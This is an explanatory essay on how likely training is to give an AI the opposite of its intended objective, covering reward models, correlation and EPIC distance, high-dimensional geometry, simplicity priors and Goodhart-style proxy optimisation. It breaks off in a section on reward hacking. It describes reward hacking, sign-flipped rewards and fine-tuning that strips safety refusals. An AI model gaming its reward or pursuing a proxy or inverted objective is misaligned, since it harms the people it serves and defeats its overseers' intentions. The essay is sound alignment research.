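# How likely a trained AI is to acquire the opposite of its intended objective

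## Close, unrelated and opposite objectives

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers want. The problem exists because developers don't write a modern system's goal by hand. They train the system on data and feedback, which leaves it with a tendency to bring about some outcomes rather than others. The intended objective, or V, is what the designers want, and the learned objective is what the trained system's behaviour in fact promotes. When training goes wrong, the learned objective differs from V.

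Suppose a company wants an assistant that gives good medical advice. The assistant it gets might be slightly off, leaning towards advice patients enjoy hearing. It might be indifferent to health, so that its advice is good or bad by accident. Or it might be deliberately harmful, working out what would hurt the patient most and recommending that. This last assistant has an inverted objective, meaning that it ranks outcomes in roughly the reverse of the intended order. A common intuition is that inversion is hardly worth worrying about, because training errors are random and random errors produce something like the indifferent assistant, which is merely useless. Testing that intuition requires some idea of where in training an objective comes from and a way to measure how far one objective is from another.

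### How a language model gets its objective

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, begin with pretraining. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, using an enormous amount of text, to make it better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue with more questions about capitals. Given a description of chest pain, it might produce a leaflet, an argument on a forum or another patient's symptoms.

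Everything after that is fine-tuning, which comes in three main kinds. According to Verma's practitioner's book *What Broke & Why* (2026), training on examples teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste by scoring outputs with a learned judge, and the newest kind teaches judgment by scoring them with a program.

When a model is trained on examples, people or, increasingly, other models write good answers, and the model learns to predict them as it earlier learned to predict web text. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, needed only about ten thousand examples by Lambert's account. The open recipe Tülu 3 later used about a million.

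In preference tuning, developers show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict the choice. The reward model gives each answer a single score r. The usual training formula sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is a curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so only differences between scores matter. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. No patient or doctor judges the answers at this stage. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for V, and training on it is how a company ends up with the slightly-off medical assistant. Lambert describes sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as one result of preference data that gives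 too much weight to sounding supportive and too little to being accurate.

In mathematics and programming, a program can replace the judge. It runs the tests or compares the final answer with the correct one, then rewards the model accordingly. This method produced reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1. It would work for a multiple-choice medical exam but not for a frightened parent's question. Leading developers in 2026 combine all of these methods over many rounds, and Lambert reports that several train separate specialist models and then merge their skills into one. A single system's learned objective therefore has several sources, and a fault in one need not affect the others.

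One more ingredient matters here. When developers train against a reward model they usually add a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from its original output distribution. The model maximises

$$r - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new model} \,\|\, \text{original model}),$$

where β sets how heavy the charge is. In the words of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, the model "must pay" for raising the probability of answers that the original considered unlikely. The price is a logarithm. If an answer has become a hundred times likelier than it was, it costs ln 100, about 4.6 units, times β. A string of nonsense that happens to fool the reward model is therefore expensive, because the original model would almost never have written it.

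This trade-off has an exact solution, in which the ideal trained model gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If β is 1 and two answers' rewards differ by 2, training multiplies the odds of the better answer over the other by about 7.4. If the sign of the reward is reversed and the penalty is unchanged, training divides those odds by about 7.4, and the result still depends on the original model's probabilities in the same way. A medical assistant trained with a reversed reward and a working penalty would therefore still write clear English, because the penalty preserves that, but its advice would drift towards the worst that the original model might plausibly have given.

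*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that the penalty limits how far a bad proxy can move the model but does not repair the proxy. Most implementations with a learned reward model still use the penalty, according to Lambert, but several recent large training runs for long reasoning dropped it and worked well.

### A scale from plus one to minus one

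Every possible answer has two scores, one from V and one from the learned objective, and the correlation between these scores measures how closely the objectives agree. At +1, the two objectives are equivalent. At zero, an answer's score from V doesn't help predict its score from the learned objective, and from here on we call such objectives "unrelated". At −1, the learned objective is the opposite of V.

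A patient reports chest pain and a numb left arm. With invented scores, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, four answers might look like this:

| Answer | Intended (V) | Close (dislikes alarming people) | Unrelated (likes long answers) | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call an ambulance now | 3 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| See a doctor today | 1 | 3 | −3 | −1 |
| Wait a week | −1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Go for a hard run | −3 | −3 | −1 | 3 |
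| Correlation with V | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| EPIC distance from V | 0 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 1 |

An assistant that picks its top-scoring answer tells the patient to see a doctor some time today under the close objective, to wait a week under the unrelated one, and to go for a run under the inverted one. Following the close objective's advice could still kill this patient. The scores in the inverted column reflect exactly as much medical knowledge as those in the intended one.

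The last row is a standard measure. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, converted correlation (ρ) into a distance between reward functions, which they named EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison:

$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

EPIC assigns a distance of 0 to equivalent reward functions, √½ (about 0.71) to uncorrelated ones, and 1 to a reward function and its negation. Before comparing two reward functions, it removes differences in overall scale and reward shaping. Shaping adds bonuses along the way that cancel out over a whole course of action, so they never change which course is best. EPIC then computes the correlation over a distribution of situations that the researcher chooses, and a different choice can give a different distance.

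Correlation is worth the extra work because simply subtracting one set of scores from the other can miss a reversal. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a reward function multiplied by a tiny number and the same function multiplied by minus that number. The two sets of scores are almost identical, but they rank every course of action in opposite orders. Correlation detects this. For tasks with a simple goal, *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) shows that the correlation is positive exactly when the reward model scores successes higher, on average, than failures. If a doctor marks each of the medical assistant's answers good or bad, comparing the reward model's average scores for the two groups therefore shows whether the correlation is positive or negative.

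The scale describes an error better than it predicts the damage. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits how much a perfectly optimised system can lose, provided that the sampled situations cover those the system later reaches. Skalse and colleagues responded that, under their own definition of worst-case loss, EPIC guarantees neither an upper nor a lower limit. EPIC distance can also be a poor guide to performance in practice. Rocamonde and colleagues used image-and-text models of four sizes as reward models to teach a simulated humanoid to kneel. The EPIC distance to human labels shrank smoothly as the models grew, but the success rate was 0% for the three smaller models and 100% for the largest.

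### Reversal in part, or only somewhere

Full inversion, where the learned objective has a correlation of −1 with V on every input, is the simplest case and probably the least representative. In a partial inversion, the learned objective reverses V only on some inputs or attributes. For example, a medical assistant might give excellent answers to 90% of questions but the worst possible answers to the other 10%, such as those about children's doses. If scores have a mean of zero and the same spread on both kinds of question, the overall correlation with V is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

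Reversed attributes behave the same way. *Proxi Antipodes*, an online essay, describes a hypothetical superintelligent AI programmed with ten values, each with an independent 2% chance of having its sign flipped. All ten come out right a little under 82% of the time. In most of the remaining cases exactly one is reversed, and the world gets everything else people hoped for but has, for instance, a life expectancy of 14 years. The 2% is an assumption, and nobody has measured anything like it. If the ten values carry equal weight and vary independently, one flip again gives a correlation of 0.8 between the intended and actual objectives. The probability of flipping all ten by separate accidents is about 10⁻¹⁷, so full inversion needs a single fault that acts on all of them at once.

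An assistant that dislikes alarming people, an assistant that poisons children and an AI with one value reversed can all have a correlation of 0.8 with the intended objective, which is an EPIC distance of 0.32. The correlation is an average over all cases, so it does not show where the errors are. For the same reason, a correlation of zero does not prove indifference. An assistant that expertly helped half its patients and expertly harmed the other half would also score zero.

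Some reversals stay hidden until circumstances change. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent behaves perfectly as long as A is available, but without A it chooses C, the worst option. For example, a medical assistant might correctly tell people in an emergency to call an ambulance, but tell someone no ambulance can reach to "sleep it off" rather than "find a doctor". If the steps between options are equal, the correlation between the user's and the agent's preferences is 0.5 over all three options, but minus one over B and C.

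They also built a reward function, Mirage, to exploit this weakness, and tested it in a simulated maze where a point has to get round a wall to a goal. Mirage matched the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gave a higher reward than the goal did. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was practically zero when sampled along an expert's routes and 0.017 when sampled from random movement. A mixture of the two reached the spot often enough to raise the distance to 0.397. Agents trained on Mirage got a true return of about −30, compared with −5 for agents trained on the true reward.

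The same experiment contains a less contrived case. One reward function, which an algorithm had inferred from demonstrations, had distances between 0.78 and 0.93, depending on the sampling. By the formula, these correspond to correlations from about −0.2 to −0.7, although nobody had deliberately reversed the reward. Agents trained on it from scratch also earned about −30. In this maze, a substantially reversed reward did the same damage as a nearly correct one with a single false attraction. Gleave and colleagues found that reward functions very close to the true one trained good agents, but larger distances are much less informative about how well agents will perform.

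### The intuition and its two claims

The best argument for dismissing inversion is that errors usually destroy information, while inversion requires keeping nearly all of it. To give the worst advice reliably, an assistant has to know medicine as well as a good assistant does and then get one thing wrong. *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* is a 2020 online discussion prompted by a 2019 coding error at OpenAI that flipped the sign of a model's reward. One participant argues that everything about an advanced AI would have to be near-perfect "except for that one bit". If the AI had a poorer grasp of human values, reversing the sign would just produce an AI that treats people as raw material.

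Even a close objective also seems to lead to outcomes unrelated to V once the system optimising it is powerful enough. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the reasoning in an essay from the series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*. On this argument, a slightly wrong objective may track V among familiar options, but extreme optimisation searches a far larger space, where the correlation breaks down, and ends in some "ultimately orthogonal and as-good-as-random direction". Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is airtight, and says that someone would have to explain when and why the correlation breaks down.

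Recent evidence also supports the intuition, but only indirectly. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits the errors of leading models into a consistent part and a part that varies between attempts. The varying share grew as the models reasoned and acted for longer, and the paper predicts failures more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The support is indirect because a model whose failures are inconsistent may have no stable objective to place on the scale, which is different from having a stable objective unrelated to V.

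Put together, the intuition makes two separate claims:

1. When training misses the intended objective, the learned objective lands near zero correlation with it.
2. An objective with zero correlation is tolerable.

The first depends on errors being random with respect to V, which is doubtful because developers aim at V. Their examples, labels and checkers contain a lot of information about V, so an error usually changes something that already correlates strongly with it. The result may be close to V, partly reversed or, if a single sign controls the whole signal, fully reversed.

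The second claim is about the average outcome. If optimising an unrelated objective amounts to drawing a random point from the space of possibilities, the result depends on how good a random point is and how much the system controls. A medical chatbot would produce a useless paragraph and the patient would close the window, but a system that runs a hospital would put every ventilator on a random setting. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, covers the extreme case of a superintelligence. It argues that flourishing people are not the most efficient solution to the overwhelming majority of problems, so a superintelligence with unrelated goals would leave no room for them.

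Someone can accept that and still hold a weaker version of the second claim, that zero correlation is a disaster but far better than the alternative. According to Reducing Suffering, the website of the writer Brian Tomasik, an AI that narrowly misses human values could cause much more suffering than one that fills the universe with paperclips, since it might create many creatures of the kind humans sympathise with, and some such outcomes would be worse than extinction.

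## The geometric argument that random errors land near unrelated

The first claim, that a missed objective lands near zero correlation with V, has a mathematical version. If we represent each possible objective as an arrow and pick one at random, it will almost never point nearly opposite V when the space has many dimensions, but often will when it has few. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many dimensions the space has.

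### Objectives as arrows

An objective gives every answer a score, so we can write it as a list of numbers. If we subtract the list's average from each number and rescale the list to length one, we get a unit vector, an arrow from the centre of a sphere to its surface. The correlation between two objectives is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In the example of the patient with chest pain, each objective scored four answers, which gave a list of four numbers. Subtracting the average removes one degree of freedom, so the arrows lie in a three-dimensional space. With 101 answers, the space would have 100 dimensions.

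Now pick an objective at random, with every direction equally likely, and let t be its cosine with V. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) derives the typical size of t. The squares of the arrow's d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. If the first axis runs along V, then t is the first coordinate, so it has a mean of zero, a variance of 1/d and a typical size of 1/√d. In 384 dimensions that is 0.051, which puts the two arrows within about 3 degrees of a right angle.

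For the full distribution, picture V as the north pole, so that t is the height of the other arrow's tip. The points at height t form a smaller sphere of radius √(1 − t²), and in many dimensions the size of a sphere falls steeply as its radius shrinks. Nearly all of the surface therefore lies close to the equator, where t is near zero. After a correction for the slope of the surface, the probability density of t is proportional to

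$$(1-t^2)^{(d-3)/2}.$$

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses this formula as a baseline for comparing texts. In 768 dimensions, over 99.7% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.11 and 0.11. Integrating the density gives the chance of a substantial reversal (a cosine below −0.5) and of a nearly complete one (below −0.9):

| Dimensions | Typical size of cosine | Chance below −0.5 | Chance below −0.9 |
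|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1/3 | 14% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 1/4 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 5.9% | 0.008% |
| 30 | 0.18 | 0.2% | 3 in a trillion |
| 100 | 0.10 | 5 in 100 million | 1 in 10³⁷ |

In one dimension, the only two arrows are V and its opposite, so a random choice picks the opposite half the time. The four-answer example is the three-dimensional case, where a random objective has a one-in-four chance of a correlation with V below −0.5.

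In *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) made precise the mathematical folklore that two random arrows in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. They proved that in d dimensions, the chance of an angle at least ε away from a right angle is at most a constant times √d (cos ε)^(d−2). A cosine of −0.5 corresponds to an ε of 30 degrees, so every ten extra dimensions cut this limit roughly fourfold. Even the most extreme angle among a large set of random arrows approaches a right angle as the number of dimensions grows, unless the size of the set grows exponentially too. In 100 dimensions, it would take about 20 million random objectives to expect one whose cosine with the intended objective is below −0.5.

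The theorem is sound, but the argument proves too much. The density is symmetric, so in 100 dimensions the chance of a cosine above 0.5 is also 5 in 100 million. If training picked objectives this way, it would almost never produce mostly helpful chatbots, yet developers have built them. A uniform draw describes a developer who has put no information about V into the system.

### Drift away from V

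A fairer version starts at V and adds errors. Suppose that training would have produced V exactly, but mislabelled examples, odd documents and other accidents add a random arrow s times as long as V. In many dimensions that arrow is almost certainly close to perpendicular to V. By Pythagoras's theorem the sum has a length of about √(1 + s²), and its cosine with V is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}.$$

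Adding noise as long as V leaves a correlation of 0.71 with V. Noise three times as long leaves 0.32, and ten times as long leaves 0.10. More noise usually weakens the intended direction without reversing it. In 100 dimensions, noise ten times as long as V pushes the correlation below zero about 16% of the time, but usually only slightly. A correlation below −0.5 would require a cosine of about −0.57 or lower between the noise itself and V, and the chance of that is less than one in a billion. Negative correlations are more common in low dimensions. In two, noise three times as long as V produces one in 39% of cases.

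Reversing V takes surprisingly little if every push points directly against it. Subtracting V twice from V gives −V, so if V has length 1, twenty such pushes of length 0.1 are enough. A hundred random pushes of the same length add up to a length of only about 1, because they mostly point in different directions, and they leave a correlation of 0.71 with the original V.

Real errors are presumably partly random and partly systematic. Suppose 10,000 pushes of length 0.1 are almost entirely random, but each leans against V by 1% of its length. The random parts add up to a length of about 10, and so do the leanings, which gives a final correlation of about −0.67. If the pushes lean towards V instead, the final correlation is about 0.74. Over a long enough run, the average lean decides the sign, however small it is compared with the random part. The drift formula assumes that this average is zero,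 which is the point in dispute.

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment on real models. Chen and colleagues added random noise to the weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then tested general knowledge, mathematics, programming and refusal of harmful requests. Scores stayed the same up to a certain amount of noise and collapsed beyond it. They call the stable region a basin. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, they established with 99% confidence that a modest amount of noise leaves the safety score unchanged in over 90% of directions. When they searched for the most damaging direction instead, the smallest step they tried destroyed every ability.

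Fine-tuning fell in between. The weight changes in an official update of Qwen behaved much like random noise. But ten steps of training on harmful requests made the model begin its answers with "Sure, here is", and its safety score quickly collapsed while its other scores did not.

These results fit the geometric argument in one respect, since random changes did nothing and then broke the model, rather than producing a competent model with the opposite aim. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024), an earlier study of safety basins, did find that models could still write fluently at noise levels where they complied with harmful requests. Those models had lost their tendency to refuse, but nothing suggests that they had acquired a wish to harm anyone. Training, however, follows whatever direction the data supply rather than a random one, and ten steps in a bad direction did what a much larger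 random change did not.

There is a further difficulty in reading objectives off weights, because the angle between two sets of weights can be very different from the angle between the objectives they produce. According to *AsFT* (2025), harmful fine-tuning moves the weights mostly at right angles to the direction in which safety training had moved them. On the geometric picture, right angles mean "unrelated", yet the behaviour gets worse. The mismatch also runs the other way. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, write a reward model's score as

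$$r = w \cdot \varphi,$$

where φ is the network's internal summary of an answer and w is the list of weights in its final layer. In their smaller model, which has roughly 2 billion parameters, w contains 2,048 numbers. Multiply those by −1 and the model ranks every pair of answers the wrong way round, although only about one parameter in a million has changed.

### How many dimensions count

So d has to be the effective dimension of the learned objective, which is the number of independent directions in which it varies. This can be far smaller than the number of parameters.

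Some of the reduction in dimensions can be calculated exactly. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) compares reward functions by angle for simulated agents that move between a finite number of states. Each reward function has one number for every combination of state and action, but many changes to those numbers don't affect which behaviour scores best. Ignoring those changes leaves |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The paper's smallest example has two states and two actions, so the reward function has four numbers but only two dimensions remain. A random reward function would then have a one-in-three chance of a cosine below −0.5 with the true one.

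The rest of the reduction is a matter of degree, because errors may favour some directions over others. A standard measure, which *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) applies to the variety of language models' answers, is the participation ratio:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where λᵢ is the variance along direction i. It equals d when the variance is the same in all directions and 1 when a single direction has all of it. With variances of 1.2 and 0.8 in two dimensions it is 1.92, and with 1.8 and 0.2 it is 1.22. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) uses a related measure based on entropy, which gives 1.96 and 1.38 for the same two cases.

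The participation ratio (PR) is approximately the right replacement for d here. If V and the learned objective both come from the same uneven spread, the expected square of their dot product is Σλᵢ², and the product of their expected squared lengths is (Σλᵢ)². The typical squared cosine is therefore about 1/PR, compared with 1/d for an even spread.

A space with a thousand directions can still be nearly one-dimensional for this purpose. For example, one direction, such as general goodness or badness, might account for half of the variance while the other 999 share the rest equally. The participation ratio would then be about 4. If V lies along the dominant direction and the variation follows a bell curve, a random objective has a 28% chance of having a cosine below −0.5 with V. If the variance were spread evenly over all thousand directions, that chance would be practically zero.

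There is good reason to doubt that the spread is even. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) compared the internal representations of transformers, the type of network behind large language models, with evenly spread random vectors. The cosines between representations were of a size that evenly spread vectors would almost never produce. These representations encode inputs, not objectives, so the comparison is only suggestive.

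Luo and colleagues came closer to measuring the effective dimension of preferences. They computed the difference between φ for the preferred answer and φ for the rejected one in 550,000 pairs of answers. They then used principal component analysis to rank the directions along which these differences vary most. The top direction, used alone as a reward model, scored 73.5% on a standard benchmark, compared with 73.3% for a final layer trained in the usual way. In a larger model the figures were 86.9% and 86.2%. Combining further directions to suit particular preferences helped, but the gains levelled off at around 100 of the 2,048 directions.

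On this evidence the effective dimension might be anywhere between about 1 and 100, and over that range the chance of a substantial reversal falls from one in two to 5 in 100 million. One caveat to the low end is that the networks that supplied φ were already reward models, and their earlier training may well have made preference such a dominant direction. Luo and colleagues also got good results with an ordinary chat model, but they combined up to 100 directions, using weights fitted to a few labelled examples. Researchers have since produced more direct evidence by making language models broadly harmful and finding directions inside them that run from good to bad behaviour.

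Principal component analysis finds a line but doesn't show which end is the good one, so Luo and colleagues note that both w and −w need considering. The structure of the data can therefore identify the most important axis without determining its sign.

### The opposite has a short description

Instead of picking directions uniformly, we could make "random" precise by supposing that a learning system favours objectives with short descriptions, as Occam's razor recommends. This is arguably closer to how neural networks behave. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) considers yes-or-no rules on 128 possible inputs. If a learner sees the right answers for 64 inputs, 2⁶⁴ rules fit them perfectly. A learner that picks uniformly among these rules does no better than chance on the other inputs, which is the "unrelated" outcome of the geometric argument. Real networks do better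 because they don't pick uniformly.

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, calculated how far one very simple network is, before training, from a uniform choice among all possible rules. With seven yes-or-no inputs and random weights that are as likely to be positive as negative, the network outputs "no" for every combination of inputs once in every 128 draws of the weights. A uniform choice would produce that rule about once in 3 × 10³⁸ draws.

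The preference for simplicity, however, does not favor an objective over its opposite. Mingard and colleagues proved a limit on a rule's complexity that depends on the number of inputs it accepts or the number it rejects, whichever is smaller, so the limit is the same if every yes and no is swapped. Similarly, a reward model whose final-layer weights are initially drawn from a distribution symmetric around zero is equally likely to start with a scoring rule or its opposite.

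Applied to objectives, the argument is that −V is just V with one more symbol. A full statement of what people want might run to millions of bits. Anyone who already has it can write down its opposite by adding a minus sign, whereas an unrelated objective of similar complexity would have to start from scratch. *thoughts on the waluigi effect* expresses the idea as a formula. It is an online reply to the conjecture that training a chatbot to have some property makes the opposite property easier to bring out, with "luigi" for the character that has the property and "waluigi" for its opposite:

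$$S(\text{waluigi} \mid \text{luigi}) \ll S(\text{waluigi}),$$

where S is complexity. The opposite character is far simpler given the original than on its own.

If each extra bit in an objective's description halves its probability, −V is half as likely as V when the minus sign takes one bit, and 1/256 as likely when it takes eight. The geometric figure for a nearly complete reversal in 100 dimensions was 1 in 10³⁷, so two reasonable readings of "random" give figures that differ by more than 30 orders of magnitude.

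This argument supports the claim that −V is much more probable than any one *equally complex* unrelated objective, but not that inversion is more likely than an unrelated objective in general. For example, "Longer answers are better" is unrelated to health and much shorter than either V or −V, so a system that favours short descriptions should favour it over both. The argument also assumes that V exists somewhere in a form that a single symbol can reverse. Program code and the final layer of a reward model have that form, but whether a chatbot stores its objective that way is an empirical question.

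### Why behaviour and simplicity cannot fix the sign

The same problem faces anyone who watches an agent and tries to work out what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Now define an anti-planner, −p, which does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. If this anti-planner receives the negative of R, the two minus signs cancel:

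$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R).$$

A rational agent that wants R and an anti-rational agent that wants −R behave identically in every situation, because the anti-rational agent always picks the action that serves its aim worst. A medical assistant that always gives excellent advice might be a competent doctor who wants patients to live, or a would-be poisoner who always picks the advice least likely to harm them. Observing more of its behavior cannot show which it is.

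Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the poisoner theory is hardly more complicated than the first description, although most people would dismiss it as needlessly complicated. Given a program for the first description, a short extra routine that inserts two minus signs produces the second. The proof requires a "reasonable" programming language, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable" that rules out a language rigged so that the true description is just the string "0" and every rival is enormously long.

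Preferring simple descriptions of a person can even lead to the wrong answer, because the simplest descriptions include degenerate ones, such as one in which the person wants nothing and all their behaviour is built in. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account, with the person's actual desires and biases, is more complex. Penalising long running times as well as long programs doesn't remove the degenerate descriptions.

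Their illustration is a poker game in which Alice has a strong hand against Bob and calls. She might want his money and think her cards are probably better. Or she might want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confident manner that his cards are better. The two reward functions are exact negatives in this hand, yet both lead her to call. Someone who could inspect Alice's reasoning might be able to tell which she has, because in the first case she estimates the odds from the cards and in the second from Bob's behaviour. This works only if the parts of her reasoning mean what they appear to mean.

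An agent with both signs reversed behaves perfectly, so it is harmless. The danger comes when a second system separates the two parts. An AI that learns human values by watching people could conclude that they want −R and are terrible at getting it, and then competently help them get it. Its objective would be inverted even if its observations were flawless. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that such a system needs normative assumptions about which desires are plausible and roughly how rational people are, and that it can't get these from observation alone. Assuming that people are perfectly rational would exclude −R in all but trivial cases. Some ambiguity would remain even then, because different reward functions can make exactly the same behaviour optimal, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out.

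Preference tuning builds an assumption of this kind into its formula, σ(r(A) − r(B)), which assumes that people choose the better answer more often than the worse one. If developers swapped A and B in the formula, the same network trained on the same comparisons would learn −r just as easily. The sign of the learned objective therefore depends on whether the people comparing answers do choose the better one more often, and on whether their choices reach the training code without being reversed.

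## How optimising an imperfect objective can defeat the intended one

A learned objective that has the right sign and correlates well with V can still lead to a bad outcome, because the correlation describes only the answers a model ordinarily gives. Optimisation selects the highest-scoring answer, which the model may hardly ever have given before.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example, in which a model chooses among three answers:

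| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Trick | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that the trick answer has a lot of. The correlation between reward and quality is 0.88 when each answer is weighted by how often the model gives it. Yet a system that simply maximised the reward would always give the trick answer, which is the worst of the three.

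The result depends on how strongly training optimises the imperfect objective, and a smaller weight β on the KL penalty makes that optimisation stronger. Average quality starts at 0.74, rises to 0.86 when β is 0.05, and falls to 0.40 when β is 0.001. This rise and fall is typical of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target.

### Dividing a budget

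High-scoring outcomes can also be bad because resources are scarce. For example, suppose an agent divides 12 units of resources among two goods that people care about, a and b, and one that they don't, c. The intended objective is V = √a + √b, so the first few units of a and b matter most. The last row of the table adds a fourth option, h, which harms people and lowers V by √h.

| What the agent maximises | a | b | c | h | V |
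|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the status quo) | 4 | 4 | 4 | – | 4.00 |
| V | 6 | 6 | 0 | – | 4.90 |
| Only a | 12 | 0 | 0 | – | 3.46 |
| Only c | 0 | 0 | 12 | – | 0 |
| −V | 0 | 0 | 12 | – | 0 |
| −V, when harm is possible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | −3.46 |

The agent that counts only a leaves people worse off than before, even though a correlates with V at 0.47 over all possible divisions of the budget. It treats b exactly as an inverted agent would, although no part of its objective is reversed.

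*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. In its model, people want more of each of several attributes of the world, but a shared constraint forces trade-offs between them. Each attribute has a lower limit. The agent's proxy rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one. If optimisation settles at a final state, every ignored attribute is at its lower limit, because otherwise the agent could score higher by trading some of what remained for an attribute the proxy counts.

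That need not be a disaster, because the lower limit may be tolerable. In the example, b cannot fall below zero, and V loses only 0.54 compared with the status quo. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger theorem, that optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes people's utility below any given level if two conditions hold. Moving the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad for people, and at least one ignored attribute must be able to fall far enough. They illustrate the theorem with a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but reward only revenue and engagement. Total utility rises at first and then falls, whichever two of the four attributes are rewarded.

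The damage comes from letting the agent change b. If it had to leave b at 4, it could only move the units of c into a, and V would reach 4.83, nearly the ideal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the ignored attributes are frozen, improving a suitable proxy also improves utility, but they concede that freezing them is hard when there are many and nobody has listed them. People could instead keep replacing the proxy as they notice what is running short. In the model, this works if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react.

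The table also shows that inversion is worse than indifference only if some states are worse for people than having no a and no b, as many people would say prolonged torture is worse than death. When harm is possible, the inverted agent uses all its resources to produce it. The indifferent agent, which values only c, still ends at zero, because harm would use up resources without producing any c. The indifferent agent could also end below zero if harm were a by-product of making c. If every two units of c produced one unit of h without using extra resources, it would end at −2.45.

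Whether c is unrelated to V depends on which situations are considered. If a, b and c vary independently, the correlation between c and V is zero. If they share a fixed budget and every division of it is equally likely, the correlation is −0.94, because every unit of c leaves one less for a and b. An objective that has nothing to do with people can therefore become almost the opposite of theirs when the two compete for the same resources. EPIC distance depends on the choice of situations in the same way.

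### Competence and information

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe a similar ordering in general terms. An agent that knows nothing about the world or its designers' wishes is useless but mostly harmless, like a robot controlled by an untrained network, which falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random function of its camera images would be much worse, because it would rearrange the world until the images scored highly. Marklund and colleagues add that an agent maximising the negative of the true reward would typically do far worse still. The corresponding values of V in the budget example are 4.00, 0 and −3.46.

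The remark about the inverted agent is an unproved claim about typical cases. They do prove a lower limit on how much information about people's preferences a safe reward function must contain. The limit is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes needed in case most turn out to be unattainable. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest the limit could be millions or billions of terabytes.

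The proof assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one future is good learns nothing about a very similar one. In a second version, the agent generalises perfectly within known clusters of outcomes but not at all between them. According to the paper, this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. Neither version fits a language model well, since such a model can infer from its training text that flooding a hospital is bad without anyone listing it.

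Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, even a little information about V is enough for some proxy to beat the uninformed agent if optimisation is weak enough, though the theorem doesn't give the threshold.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when there exists a proxy that is safe however hard a system optimises it. They call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies (ways of behaving) in opposite orders, so that switching between those policies can raise one reward while lowering the other.

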